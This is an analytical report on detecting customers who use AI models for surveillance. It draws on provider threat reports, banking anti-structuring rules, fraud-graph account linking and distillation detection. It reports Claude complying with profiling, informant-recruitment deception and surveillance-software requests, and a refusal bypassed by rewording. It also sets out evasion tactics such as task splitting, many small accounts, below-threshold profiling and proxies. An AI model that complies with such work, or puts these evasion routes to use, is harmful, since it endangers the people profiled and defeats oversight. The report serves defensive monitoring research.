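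| Entity resolution and triage | Human rights documentation | Witness reports merged, and posts searched for evidence of attacks | An established group holds the records and protects the witnesses |

Some of these facts are easier for a provider to check than others. Banking licences and court cases are usually public record, and a provider could look them up once per customer. It is harder to establish where a list came from, and harder still to establish what happens to the answers, which can change after the provider has checked.

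Anthropic expressly permits content moderation, in which a platform removes posts under its own rules. But the platform breaks Anthropic's policy if it looks for the same posts because a ministry asked it to censor them, even though the prompts and scores could be identical.

Money-laundering screening also only partly fits Anthropic's reason for permitting it, which is that people have agreed to it. Each check compares two records, one for an account holder who may well have agreed and one for a person on the sanctions list who has not.

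Anthropic's exceptions don't list some legitimate uses that resemble surveillance. Epidemiologists can work with anonymised records without breaking the policy. But contact tracing follows named people's movements, sometimes under a legal power and without their consent, so the clause on tracking, read literally, would forbid it. Anthropic probably wouldn't enforce the clause against a health department, but a detector built from the policy's wording would flag the department's contact tracing.

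### Broad and narrow definitions

A broad rule is attractive mainly because a provider can enforce it using what it sees. OpenAI doesn't have to prove why a customer wanted to know 25 strangers' politics, because its policy already forbids inferring them. With a rule based on purpose, an operator can deny the purpose or never mention it.

But a broad rule also covers a lot of work that few people would call surveillance. Lee and colleagues, for example, tested how well models infer party allegiance, which meant classifying individuals by a sensitive attribute. If OpenAI enforced its current wording literally, nobody could repeat that study without an exception, although studies like it show the public what these models can infer. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Muir, Burnat and Joinson, 2026) compared five providers' terms as of November 2025, found that the restrictions varied substantially,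 and identified particular complications for security research, computational social science and psychological studies.

Exceptions can reduce the problem, but they make the rules harder to follow. Anthropic's 2025 *usage policy update* says that its earlier exceptions for police back-office and analytical tools had sometimes made it hard to tell what was permitted. An exception also needs a boundary that someone can check, because otherwise a surveillance company could claim an exemption for journalism by calling its product a news-monitoring service.

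A narrow rule, such as one that forbids only illegal surveillance, gives customers a clearer standard and leaves most reporters and academics unrestricted. But much mass analysis is lawful, so a provider that enforced only the law would have no grounds to object if a US agency used the commercial data that worried Amodei to build profiles of millions of people.

Rules based on purpose fall in between, but they become hard to apply when good and bad actors both intend harm to the target. A human rights group might unmask soldiers who boast about an attack from pseudonymous accounts, hoping a court will imprison them. A security ministry might unmask protesters with the same hope. Anthropic forbids unmasking people in order to harm them, and prison is a harm in both cases. Someone at the provider has to judge whose cause is legitimate in order to treat the two differently.

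It seems more practical to use one definition for detection and another for deciding cases. The detector can look for the act and estimate the number of people, since both leave traces in the calls. A reviewer can then ask the customer about consent and purpose, starting with the outside facts in the table. This review won't always favour innocent customers. A surveillance contractor may have better paperwork than a small newsroom, which may refuse to describe its investigation to protect a source.

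## What surveillance have AI companies found on their own services?

Anthropic's threat report of 10 September 2026 is the fullest public record of customers breaking these rules. One chapter describes surveillance operations that the company shut down between January and July, most run by government bodies or contractors in China, Iran and Mali. The chapter contains seven long case studies and three shorter ones linked to Iran.

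Operators used Claude in two ways in these cases. Some had it read data about people and turn it into profiles, scores or reports. Others had it write surveillance software, while other systems processed the data. A provider would need to look for different signs of each use, because analysis produces long runs of similar calls, while software development looks like any other programming project.

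### Operations in which Claude read the data

In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account used to build a commercial product for locating and classifying social media users in Iran and the Persian Gulf. Anthropic attributes the account to S2T Unlocking Cyberspace, apparently an Israeli-Singaporean intelligence vendor, or to someone acting for it. The operator sent Claude posts in batches of about 25. Claude sorted the users into six groups (urban, clerical, military, youth, diaspora and rural) and estimated their locations and political leanings. It also wrote Arabic briefings that broke down sentiment by Gulf nationality and recommended counternarratives.

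The same operator had Claude write posts in four languages for invented people on both sides of Iranian politics, and was preparing more than 255 fake accounts. Anthropic reports no refusals, so Claude seems to have complied with the requests for both the profiling and the personas. The company caught the project at the pilot stage and found no sign that the operator had used the fake accounts on real targets. The product closely resembles one in an S2T brochure that journalists found among leaked Colombian military files in 2023.

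Another operator, working in Chinese, tracked Uyghurs in Syria, including members of armed units that had joined the new Syrian army. Separate software extracted messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. The operator used Claude to match identities across platforms, map people's contacts and pick out people who might be vulnerable because of money trouble, family separation or disillusionment. The operator singled out people with relatives still in Xinjiang, the Uyghurs' home region in China. The Chinese authorities could use those relatives as leverage.

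Claude then helped to recruit informants over several days. It drafted messages in Syrian Arabic, translated replies as they came in and, playing an expert consultant, checked the deception for mistakes. It refused several requests for covert interrogation and for large numbers of fake personas, but the profiling and recruitment went ahead. Within one customer's work, the operation moved from triaging communications collected in bulk to targeted surveillance of a few chosen people.

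A Chinese religious affairs operation used several accounts to compile files on Catholic cardinals, the leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, Tibetan Buddhists and Falun Gong practitioners. Some subjects were private citizens. Each file followed a template with headings for the person's scandals, activities related to China, and weaknesses that officials could exploit. The operator also collected birth dates, immigration dates and floor plans of religious buildings. According to Anthropic, a single office now uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. Anthropic reports no refusals here either.

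Three more Chinese accounts worked on "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest and dissent:

- A city's cyber police unit used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to query a government surveillance database and produce daily reports on sensitive incidents.
- A police academy student asked for a weekly stability report, and Claude refused. After the student reworded the request, Claude produced guidance that named 10 private citizens and sorted them by treatment, such as intercepting their petitions, summoning them for coercive talks or monitoring their movements.
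- A local state security bureau generated daily briefings on dissidents abroad and requested the meeting point, route and end point of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. It wrote up its method as a manual for colleagues.

Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards performed unevenly in this group. The student got around a refusal, and in another case Claude complied over many sessions without any intervention.

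Anthropic found an operator using Claude to turn 15 to 30 or more news articles a day into government briefings, and judged that the operator was probably a contractor. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity and rewrote it in official terms, changing "Taiwan government" to "Taiwan authorities", for example. Some briefings recommended enforcement actions that only a state could carry out. The system ran with little human involvement, and Anthropic mentions no refusals by Claude.

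In one of the shorter cases, an Iran-linked operator did the same kind of work from an existing list of targets, using Claude to build and run a tool that filled in profiles of hundreds of people in Israel and the Jewish diaspora.

### Operations in which Claude wrote the software

Two units linked to Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies held a total of 16 accounts. One built a web interface for Arman, a case-management system in which a person's file includes their national identity number, beliefs, criminal record, social media accounts and a tab marked "action". The same unit ran a network analysis of 155,216 tweets, which listed 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The unit belonged to an organisation that claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though that figure covers all of the organisation's work, not its use of Claude specifically.

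The other unit, based in Qom, used Claude to build tools to unmask users of a messaging service, find the person behind a phone number and collect national identity numbers through a fake web page. Its main product was a Firefox extension that was disguised as a prayer-times utility and collected users' identities from social networks. Claude refused requests that openly asked for profiling or propaganda, but it complied with many of the requests for surveillance software.

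In Mali, one subscriber used Claude to design Lakana 360, a platform that monitors roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks. Anthropic believes the subscriber was a consultant working with the state intelligence service. The platform collects call records, text messages and voice calls. It can also recognise a speaker across different SIM cards, flag people who use encryption, infer secret meetings and match people against the national biometric registry.

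Lakana 360 can also generate a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the consultant had the warrant check removed from the dossier component and had it set to keep data indefinitely. Anthropic reports no refusals by Claude. The ban ended Claude's part in the project but did not affect the platform, which runs on local models.

Lakana 360 is the chapter's clearest case of population-scale surveillance. Claude was used to write the program, not to read the intercepted messages, so a monitor that counted the people described in prompts could have missed it. The requests were probably more revealing than a batch of posts, because a developer has to specify what the software should do, and few phone companies would ask for a feature that detects clandestine meetings.

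Smaller tools are harder to judge. A program that finds the name behind a phone number could serve a caller-identification app, and many businesses collect public usernames. A developer can also split a revealing project into tasks that look ordinary on their own. Another Iranian operator in the report did this while building malware and phishing pages aimed at people inside Iran. Claude refused nine out of ten direct, plainly malicious requests, but its safeguards were less consistent when the operator split the work into smaller tasks across later sessions.

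### How the accounts came to light

Anthropic doesn't say how it first noticed any of the seven main operations, but it says somewhat more about how it found related accounts. It found a second group of accounts through infrastructure shared with the news-briefing operator, and two of the three stability maintenance operations used the same commercial VPN exit, the server through which their traffic reached the internet. Linkage like this only helps once an investigator already has a suspicious account.

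Other chapters briefly explain how cases were found. Anthropic found a Malaysian election-manipulation platform through "internal detections", which could mean anything from a content classifier to a rule about account behaviour. A tip from OpenAI started the investigation that uncovered a Kenyan propaganda operation. Several other influence cases came from internal investigations.

Some of those influence operations also involved profiling. The Malaysian platform used census data and millions of voter records to profile and target voters across all 222 parliamentary constituencies. People working for an Iranian opposition group collected material from over 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by attributes such as city, age, political alignment and arrest history. Anthropic classifies both as influence operations, so a count of its surveillance cases would leave them out.

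Outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic recognised surveillance or noticed something else unless they know what first drew attention to an account. Five of the seven operations were based in China or Iran, where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Customers there have to disguise their location to get an account, and a provider can look for that without reading any prompts. A surveillance company in a supported country wouldn't need to disguise its location, so this check wouldn't find it.

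The chapter also doesn't report how long most accounts were active before the bans or how many innocent customers Anthropic investigated. The cases therefore show that Anthropic's methods can find surveillance, but they can't be used to estimate what share of it the methods find or the detector's precision.

### What OpenAI and Google have found

OpenAI's best-known case is China's "cyber special operations", which its February 2026 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models*, lists among covert influence campaigns. CyberScoop reported that the evidence came from a single account, whose user had ChatGPT review and edit reports on the programme. Those reports described a worldwide effort to harass and silence China's critics.

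The user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, also wanted help with a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI learned about a large programme because one participant wanted help with the writing, though most of the work took place elsewhere. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that operators may use different AI models at different stages, which leaves each provider with only part of the evidence.

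OpenAI's cases from 2025 are closer to surveillance software. In February, the company described accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales pitches for a tool that monitored protests in the West for Chinese security services. The tool appeared to run on another company's model. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), which OpenAI published in October, describes a user who asked for help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records. A proposal is easier to recognise than any model calls the finished system might make, because it has to explain the system's purpose to a buyer.

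OpenAI also says in the October 2025 report that it focuses on patterns of behaviour rather than isolated interactions. Its June and October 2026 reports are mainly about influence operations, but the June report, *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, lists attempts to "surveil communities" among the abuses OpenAI aims to disrupt.

In November 2025, Google's threat intelligence group reported that APT42, an Iranian espionage group, had tried to use Google's Gemini model to build a program that would answer plain-language questions about a collection of personal data. APT42 gave Gemini descriptions of its data tables so that the program could link a phone number to its owner, trace a person's travel or list everyone who shared some attribute. Searches like these make such a collection useful, and Google could tell that APT42 was planning them without having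 access to the collection itself.

### Which operators are likely to be missing

Most of the operators in Anthropic's main cases gave clear signs of what they were doing:

| Operation | Signs of purpose | Size, where Anthropic gives it |
|---|---|---|
| S2T platform | Briefings in the style of government reports, and fake personas from the same account | About 25 posts per batch; no total |
| Uyghurs in Syria | Recruitment scripts and bids for government surveillance contracts | Over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels |
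| Religious affairs desk | State security templates, orders to adopt "China's standpoint", and a user who claimed to be an information security officer for the Chinese state | Thousands of investigations a month |
| Stability maintenance | Police categories for controlling people, and a prompt casting Claude as a state intelligence analyst | 10 citizens named in one case; daily reports in two others |
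| News briefings | A prompt casting Claude as a public opinion analyst serving the Chinese government | 15 to 30 or more articles a day |
| Iranian units | Source code from a state case-management system | 155,216 tweets and 39 named accounts |
| Lakana 360 | Specifications for interception, watch lists and dossiers without a warrant | About 25 million SIM cards, monitored outside Claude |

Most of the surveillance operations a provider finds can have explicit signs of surveillance even if most operations on its service don't. Suppose that 100 operations are running on a service and 30 of them leave explicit signs. If the provider finds half of those 30 but only 2% of the other 70, it will find about 15 with signs and one or two without. More than 90% of the operations it finds will have explicit signs, compared with 30% of all the operations.

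The proportion of operators who are this open is unknown. It may be most of them, because signs of purpose often make the answers more useful. Someone who wants a briefing in a ministry's format, for example, has to give the model the format. But a neutral form with fields for location and politics works without any sign of purpose. The S2T batches came closest to that, though the same account was also producing government-style briefings and fake personas, either of which could have exposed it.

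Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says it selected the "most notable and novel" activity and that these cases aren't typical misuse. A Chinese state security bureau that wrote its own manual on using AI is much more likely to appear in a report than a company that built profiles from public posts, which might simply lose its account.

Providers can also lose sight of operators after acting against them. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that some had switched to open-source models when safeguards or bans became too much trouble (*Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*). Other operators may never have been the provider's customers. CyberScoop reports that the requests Chinese AI companies secretly relayed to Claude to copy its abilities included surveillance footage of a tracked person.

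None of the seven main cases looks like the register of 25 million people that a customer could build from a million calls. The religious affairs desk's output would be about 100 investigations a day if "thousands" means 3,000 a month. Even the Iranian tweets are a small bulk-processing job. If Claude had read all 155,216 of them in batches of 25, it would have needed about 6,200 calls, which would have cost around $2 at the batch rate used earlier. The published cases don't show whether nobody has built such a register with Claude or somebody has and Anthropic didn't notice.

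Finding out would take a search that doesn't depend on explicit signs. Reviewers could examine customers at random, but at the base rate assumed earlier, ten operators among 100,000 customers, they would have to check about 10,000 customers to expect to find one. A provider could more easily have its own staff run simulated profiling jobs on invented people from ordinary accounts, without stating their purpose, and count how many its investigators find. The result would depend on how realistic the simulations were, but it would give an estimate of the detection rate for operators who don't announce their purpose.

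### What Citizen Lab researchers ask for

Three researchers at the Citizen Lab, a University of Toronto group that studies digital threats to activists and journalists, responded to Anthropic's report in Just Security on 12 October 2026. In *How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) call on AI companies to help curb misuse by governments that pursue critics abroad. A summary on the news site anoni.net, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), sets out their recommendations on disclosure and notification, detection and refusal, and preservation of evidence. The researchers also want companies to treat transnational repression as a separate category from domestic surveillance and influence operations.

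The researchers praise the detail in Anthropic's report but stress that it covers only what one company could detect over a short period. They suspect that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI face similar operations, and they object that there is no standard format for reporting them. OpenAI does publish cases, as the examples above show, so the problem is mainly that companies' reports are hard to compare. A common format could require each company to state how it first noticed an operation, how long the account had been active, how many calls it made and which requests the model refused. Anthropic's chapter includes some of the refusals but does not consistently provide the other details.

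Google and Apple, which the researchers cite as examples, already warn their own users when state-backed attackers target them. Warning targets is harder for AI companies because the people who appear in a surveillance customer's prompts are usually not the AI provider's users, and the provider may know them only by a social media handle. The researchers therefore recommend warning whole communities, in languages and formats they can understand.

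Anthropic says it shares information with authorities and industry partners where appropriate, but doesn't mention contacting the people profiled. A community warning would have been feasible for the Uyghur diaspora journalists one operator planned to target with mass complaints and bot campaigns. A warning like that would help the 10 citizens the police academy student singled out much less, because they live under the police force involved, and a direct message from a foreign company might put them in more danger.

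Pundyk and colleagues suggest detecting surveillance by looking for a combination of social media monitoring, geolocation, vulnerability profiling and inference of political leanings, rather than relying on obvious keywords. This would help with operators who avoid security vocabulary. The combination fits the Syrian operation well, and the S2T platform had at least three of the four elements. The news-briefing system fits less well because it mainly scored articles. In Mali, the relevant abilities appeared as features of a program that Claude was helping to write.

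Flagging this combination would also catch some innocent customers. A polling company that studies social media users' politics by region shares three of the four elements with S2T. Vulnerability profiling probably separates them best, since a pollster has little reason to look for people who are easy to pressure because of debt or a relative in custody. If the elements appear in different calls or accounts, only a stateful monitor could detect the combination.

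The researchers credit Anthropic with stopping several operations before they were deployed at scale, but note that rewording a request sometimes got past a refusal. Anthropic says it improved its detection after every case and is using the failures in the stability maintenance cases to develop new safeguards and train its models. It hasn't published before-and-after figures for these cases, so outsiders can't check whether the student's second request would fail today.

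Some digital campaigns against exiles have led to physical harm, and then to lawsuits and criminal investigations. According to the Chinese edition of the anoni.net summary, *生成式 AI 用在跨國鎮壓的案例與 AI 業者的因應* (2026), the researchers therefore recommend that companies keep detailed records of incidents, including evidence of who was responsible. They acknowledge that the law on what companies should keep varies by country and remains contested.

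Bans, improved detection and shared intelligence don't meet that request by themselves. A lawsuit may begin years after the surveillance, but OpenAI keeps abuse logs for only up to 30 days by default, and it has no prompts to preserve from customers with zero data retention. A provider could make an exception and save whatever it still holds when it closes an account for surveillance. It would then hold the operator's dossiers, including the victims' profiles, and would have to protect them from the governments that ordered them. As of 8 November, anoni.net had found no public response from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind or xAI to the recommendations.

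## What do fraud detection and API abuse monitoring contribute?

Banks have spent decades looking for customers who split a suspicious transaction into ordinary-looking pieces. AI companies now face a similar problem with rivals who copy their models through thousands of small accounts. These defences were designed for other purposes, but they deal with the same difficulty as detecting surveillance, because the harm appears only when someone adds up many small acts.

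### Small deposits that count as one

The US Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 requires banks to report large cash transactions to the government, and the threshold has been $10,000 since 1972. At first, someone with $30,000 in drug money could stay below it by making four deposits of $7,500, each as ordinary as a shop's weekly takings.

In 1987 the Treasury told banks to add separate cash transactions together, according to GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a review by the US Congress's audit office. The current rule, eCFR's *Aggregation*, treats several cash transactions as one if the bank knows that they are by or for the same person and they total more than $10,000 in one business day. All of a bank's domestic branches count as one institution, so transactions at different branches are added together too. The bank then files a currency transaction report, which gives names, addresses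 and identity numbers but doesn't accuse anyone of wrongdoing.

A money-transfer company once asked FinCEN, the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, about a customer who had given cash to two of its agents on the same day to send to the same person. Like a stateless monitor, each agent had information about only one transaction. Only the company knew about both and could add them together, and the applicable rule depends on what the institution as a whole knows.

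The adding-up rule applies regardless of motive, but splitting transactions to avoid the report is a separate offence called structuring. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, guidance from the council of US bank regulators, explains that structuring can involve any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days, even if the cash never exceeds $10,000 at any one bank on any single day. But the customer must have meant to evade the report, so a bank shouldn't assume that someone who deposits $9,900 on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday is structuring. It should first look at the account's history and at what it knows about the customer.

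Under US law, then, a numerical threshold determines when a bank must make a record, but whether anyone did wrong depends on their purpose. This resembles the split between detector and reviewer suggested earlier. A provider could count the people a customer profiles across all the customer's keys and accounts, and send the case to a reviewer once the total passes, say, 10,000 in a day. An operator who knew the limit could profile 9,999 people a day and finish a register of a million in just over 100 days. To catch that, a provider that keeps prompts for 30 days would have to keep a running total for longer.

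GAO found that banks struggle to tell whether a small transaction will later become part of a large total. Some collect the depositor's details for every transaction, others start at $500, and three large banks collect none below $10,000. A provider that wants to count people also has to choose when to start, and starting from the first call means analysing everybody's prompts.

Aggregation can also group unrelated activity. One bank told GAO about reports that named more than 750 parties, and investigators complained that large combined reports can mix unrelated transactions and hide the money trail. Fixed thresholds also become outdated. Adjusted for inflation, $10,000 in 1972 would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and a threshold at that level would have cut the number of reports by at least 90% each year since 2014. Businesses' use of AI is growing much faster than prices, so a threshold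 set at a fixed number of people would probably be out of date within a year or two.

Some structuring happens before the money reaches the bank, for example when a criminal buys money orders at several shops. The FFIEC tells banks to look for signs of this, such as consecutive serial numbers or the same handwriting on many money orders. A provider could look for similar signs that a customer is dividing work among companies. If the records in a customer's prompts are numbered and two out of every three numbers are missing, the missing records may be going to other companies.

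### Checking who the customer is

Banks also have to verify who their customers are and keep that information up to date, which the industry calls customer due diligence or "know your customer". For a business, this includes identifying the beneficial owners, the people who own or control it. Banks use these checks to learn what kind of activity to expect from each customer. For example, weekly cash deposits of $9,000 are normal for a restaurant but would be unusual for a software consultant.

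US regulators are relaxing some of this. Gayed (2026), in *FinCEN Just Moved to Kill a Form Banks File 5 Million Times*, describes a 19 November proposal to stop requiring institutions to re-verify an existing business customer's owners each time it opens another account. The 14,554 institutions concerned open about 5.46 million business accounts a year. PYMNTS's *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers* (2026) reports that the Treasury may also consider how long a bank has known a customer. AI providers would probably also benefit more from a thorough check at the start, repeated when a customer's behaviour changes, than from having the same form filled in many times.

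A bank that has an idea of what a customer does can compare the customer's activity with their own past activity, as FFIEC recommends for the two $9,900 deposits, and with a peer group of customers of a similar kind and size. A laundrette that takes in four times as much cash as other laundrettes on similar streets may just be popular, but the bank has a reason to ask where the cash comes from.

Both comparisons could work on model traffic. Suppose an online retailer has 200,000 shoppers, but its account sends prompts describing five million different people. That doesn't fit the business, however ordinary each prompt looks. Or suppose the typical retailer asks about a person's beliefs in fewer than one call in a thousand, and this one does so in four calls out of ten. The account is then far outside the normal range for retailers, even though no single call breaks the rules.

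Peer comparison only works if the provider compares a customer with the right group. A surveillance vendor that registers as a market research company may look average, because other market research companies fill in similar forms about similar people. The provider could still ask such a customer who its clients are, much as banks ask about beneficial owners.

Anthropic can already require customers to verify their identity when it detects signs of resale or of use from an unsupported country, and it bans those who don't. But proxy services, which resell access to people who can't get it directly, often use API keys stolen from legitimate companies, whose genuine identities will pass the check.

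Resale creates another gap, because the account holder may not be the person using the model. Anthropic found that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek was secretly passing some of its customers' requests to Claude. Those customers included engineers building a case-management system for a Chinese police bureau, with a tool that compared people's movements against police records. The footage of a tracked person, mentioned earlier, came through Moonshot, another Chinese AI company, from a user who was probably affiliated with the Chinese military. Even a perfect check of the account holder would have identified only an AI company or a proxy service, not the users whose requests it was passing on.

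### How many alerts turn out to be useful

Besides adding up cash, banks generally must file a suspicious activity report when they identify a suspicious transaction of $5,000 or more, according to GAO. In practice, software checks transactions against a set of rules and raises alerts, an analyst reviews each alert, and the bank reports the transactions that still seem suspicious.

The most detailed figures on what happens to the alerts come from the Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for banks. In its *Getting to Effectiveness*, 19 large US banks said they had reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. At the banks that kept track, a median of 4% of the reports led to follow-up questions from law enforcement. If that share held for all 19 banks, about one alert in 625 led to such questions.

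The banks wanted lighter rules, so they had a reason to publish unflattering numbers. A report that got no follow-up may also have been correct, since the police may have read it and had no questions, or no time. But the first step of the calculation agrees with *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a Columbia University white paper, which puts false alarms at roughly 90% to 95% of alerts. If each alert is treated as one flagged customer, that is a precision of roughly 5% to 10%. The 19 banks employed over 14,000 people on this and related compliance work, at a cost of about $2.4 billion.

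FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) counts 4.8 million suspicious activity reports and 21.5 million currency transaction reports nationwide. According to GAO, law enforcement agencies used FinCEN's search system to view only about 5.4% of the currency transaction reports filed from 2014 to 2023.

The reports seldom start an investigation, but they very often contain something about a person whom investigators already suspect. In fiscal 2025, 11.7% of the investigations opened by the US tax authority's criminal division began with a bank's filing, while 88.6% had at least one filing about the main subject. FinCEN also cites a survey in which 91% of users found the data valuable. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that officials will always say they value more information, and that the survey doesn't show what they achieved with it.

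A provider could expect something similar. Weak flags on many accounts would rarely justify closing any one of them, but they could help an investigator who has found one bad account look for others connected to it. The drawback is that the provider keeps suspicions on file about many innocent customers.

### Linking accounts with graphs

A customer can evade monitoring that totals activity separately for each account by opening several accounts. Payment companies address this with a graph that links accounts with something in common, such as a card or a device, and they score each group of connected accounts together. This is entity resolution again, applied here to the company's own customers.

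The edges differ a lot in strength, as the match weight introduced earlier, log₂(m/u), shows. Suppose 40% of customers have an address with the same big email provider. Two unrelated accounts will both use that provider 16% of the time. If each owner always uses one provider, two accounts with the same owner will both use it 40% of the time, so the match adds log₂(0.40/0.16), or 1.3 points. Now suppose one in a million pairs of unrelated accounts share a payment card, as do 30% of pairs with the same owner. A shared card then adds 18.2 points. Because a match on a common email provider adds so little, the fraud detector in *RGH-GNN* (2026) links accounts that share an email domain but leaves out the common providers.

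*Fraud Detection Through Large-Scale Graph Clustering with Heterogeneous Link Transformation* (Liu, 2025) covers 25 million accounts on a large payment platform and 43 million links between them, collected over 90 days. Liu separates hard links from soft links. A hard link is a shared phone number, email address, payment card, bank account or national identity number, and it strongly suggests one owner. A soft link is a shared device, browser cookie or IP address (the network address a request comes from), which two strangers in the same café might also share.

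The method first merges each group of accounts connected by hard links into a "super-node". Suppose accounts A, B and C share cards and phone numbers, and D and E share a bank account. These five accounts become two super-nodes. If A and D have also used the same device, and C and E the same IP address, the method adds up these soft links and joins the two super-nodes with an edge of weight 2.

On the real data, merging reduced the 25 million accounts to 7.7 million super-nodes. Of these, 68% contained only one account, and the largest contained 847. A second program gives each super-node a position described by 128 numbers, so that super-nodes joined by heavy edges or sharing the same neighbours end up close together. A third program looks for dense groups among these positions and can leave some super-nodes ungrouped. Each group gets a risk score based on its size, its density and known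 signs of fraud among its members, and analysts start with the highest-scoring groups.

This roughly doubled coverage, the share of known fraudulent accounts that fell into a detected group, compared with using hard links alone. It also found some rings whose members had no hard links. Treating all links as equal worked less well because it produced huge groups that mixed fraudsters with ordinary users. Liu reports that precision stayed high but gives no figures for precision or coverage in the comparison of methods. Coverage also can't account for undiscovered fraud.

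An AI provider has most of the same information, since customers pay with cards, register email addresses and connect from IP addresses. But it lacks records of transfers between accounts, which can help detect money laundering. In *Network Embedding Analysis for Anti-Money Laundering Detection*, Bonato and Szava (2025) used payments between more than a million bank accounts to narrow down suspicious cycles, in which money passes through several accounts and returns to where it started. AI customers don't normally send one another anything through the provider.

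Unlike a bank, the provider has text to compare. If two seemingly unconnected accounts send the same 500-word instructions followed by different people's posts, the matching instructions are quite strong evidence of a link, unless they come from a public template. The provider could also notice when one account works through records 1 to 50,000 and another continues from 50,001. Both comparisons require the provider to keep the prompts, or at least a fingerprint of them.

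### How Anthropic caught companies copying its model

Anthropic has already used account linking against customers who spread their work across many accounts. Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, is normal when the other model's owner agrees. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission. It reported that they had together used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and over 16 million exchanges, more than 13 million of them by MiniMax.

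In September, Anthropic reported a much larger campaign by Alibaba, with over 151 million exchanges between May and July. Most accounts in these campaigns did rather little:

| Campaign | Accounts | Exchanges | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, reported in February | about 24,000 | over 16 million | about 670 in total |
| Alibaba, on its busiest day | over 3,500 | nearly 3 million | about 860 that day |
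| Zhipu, ten days in June | 273 | 770,609 | about 280 a day |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | over 1,500 | over 400,000 | about 13 a day |
| Moonshot, ten days of relayed requests | 5,380 | almost 300,000 | about 6 a day |

The million-person profiling job priced earlier came to about 67,000 calls a day. Spread over as many accounts as Moonshot had, those calls would average about 12 a day per account, fewer than many people send by hand.

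Anthropic named several signals that exposed the February campaigns. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, which suggested that a program was balancing the load between them. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made the connection harder to see, but request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. Anthropic traced MiniMax through similar metadata and checked the timing against the company's published product plans. When Anthropic released a new model during that campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. Other AI companies that had seen the same actors confirmed some of the findings.

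The prompts were also evidence, but only when viewed together. One example Anthropic gives is a prompt that tells Claude it is an expert data analyst and asks for insights backed by complete reasoning. Many honest customers write prompts like that. Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability.

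Banning accounts one at a time didn't work, because the proxy services replaced them. One such service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests. Alibaba's first pool of nearly 5,000 accounts used disposable email addresses, virtual payment cards and connections routed through people's homes, which together remove most of the hard and soft links in Liu's graph. When Anthropic banned that pool, Alibaba quickly moved to a second one. Anthropic now tries to trace such accounts to an organisation before acting against all of them together.

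The second pool also shows how linking accounts goes wrong. Some of its accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because several companies had hired the same proxy networks. If a provider had treated shared infrastructure as shared ownership in its graph, it would have merged three competitors into one. In surveillance detection, the same mistake could link a dissident who uses a proxy service to get around a national block with a security bureau that uses the same service.

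### Why surveillance is harder to catch

Linking accounts, comparing customers with their peers and checking identities would all help a provider look for surveillance. But fraud and anti-copying teams have some advantages that a team looking for surveillance wouldn't.

Payment companies can find out when their fraud detection is right. If a thief uses a stolen card, the owner sees the charge and disputes it, and the company learns which account was responsible. Liu's risk indicators include counts of such disputes. Banks get much less feedback on money laundering, because no customer complains about it. According to the ABA Banking Journal, GAO found that law enforcement agencies mostly don't record how they use banks' reports, so FinCEN can't give banks comprehensive feedback. Surveillance is more like laundering than card theft, because people listed in a surveillance register usually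 don't know it exists and so can't complain.

Few cases have been confirmed, so a provider has little data for training or testing a detector. The available cases, like those Anthropic published, come mostly from operators who stated their purpose. A detector trained on them might learn to recognise openly declared surveillance and miss operators who conceal their purpose.

The law also defines what banks should look for, such as structuring, and specifies where they must send suspicious activity reports. US banks that register for the purpose may share information about suspected laundering with one another. FinCEN counts more than 7,200 registered institutions, but only about 1.4% of suspicious activity reports mention such sharing. Institutions that neglect their legal duties can face large penalties, and FinCEN imposed over $1.3 billion in civil penalties in fiscal 2025.

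AI providers have no comparable definition or reporting channel for surveillance by their customers. Anthropic shares technical details of copying campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities, and it could do the same for surveillance. But the authority a provider would normally notify is sometimes the one running the surveillance, as in Mali, where the security services ordered Lakana 360.

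Providers also have less incentive to stop surveillance than to stop copying. A copying campaign takes something valuable from the provider, while a surveillance customer pays the provider and harms other people. This probably explains part of the effort that has gone into stopping distillation. Providers do act against surveillance, as the bans described earlier show, but they lack the commercial pressure they face over copying and the legal pressure banks face over money laundering.

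The largest difference may be in the traffic. Companies copying a model send prompts that ordinary customers rarely send. DeepSeek, for instance, prompted Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a completed answer and write it out step by step. The table lists the signals Anthropic named and how each would work on a profiling job.

| Signal | In a copying campaign | In a profiling job |
|---|---|---|
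| Shared payment methods, IP addresses and request data | Tied many accounts to one company | Just as useful, if the operator has several accounts |
| Coordinated timing | Showed a program dividing work among accounts | Just as useful, if the operator has several accounts |
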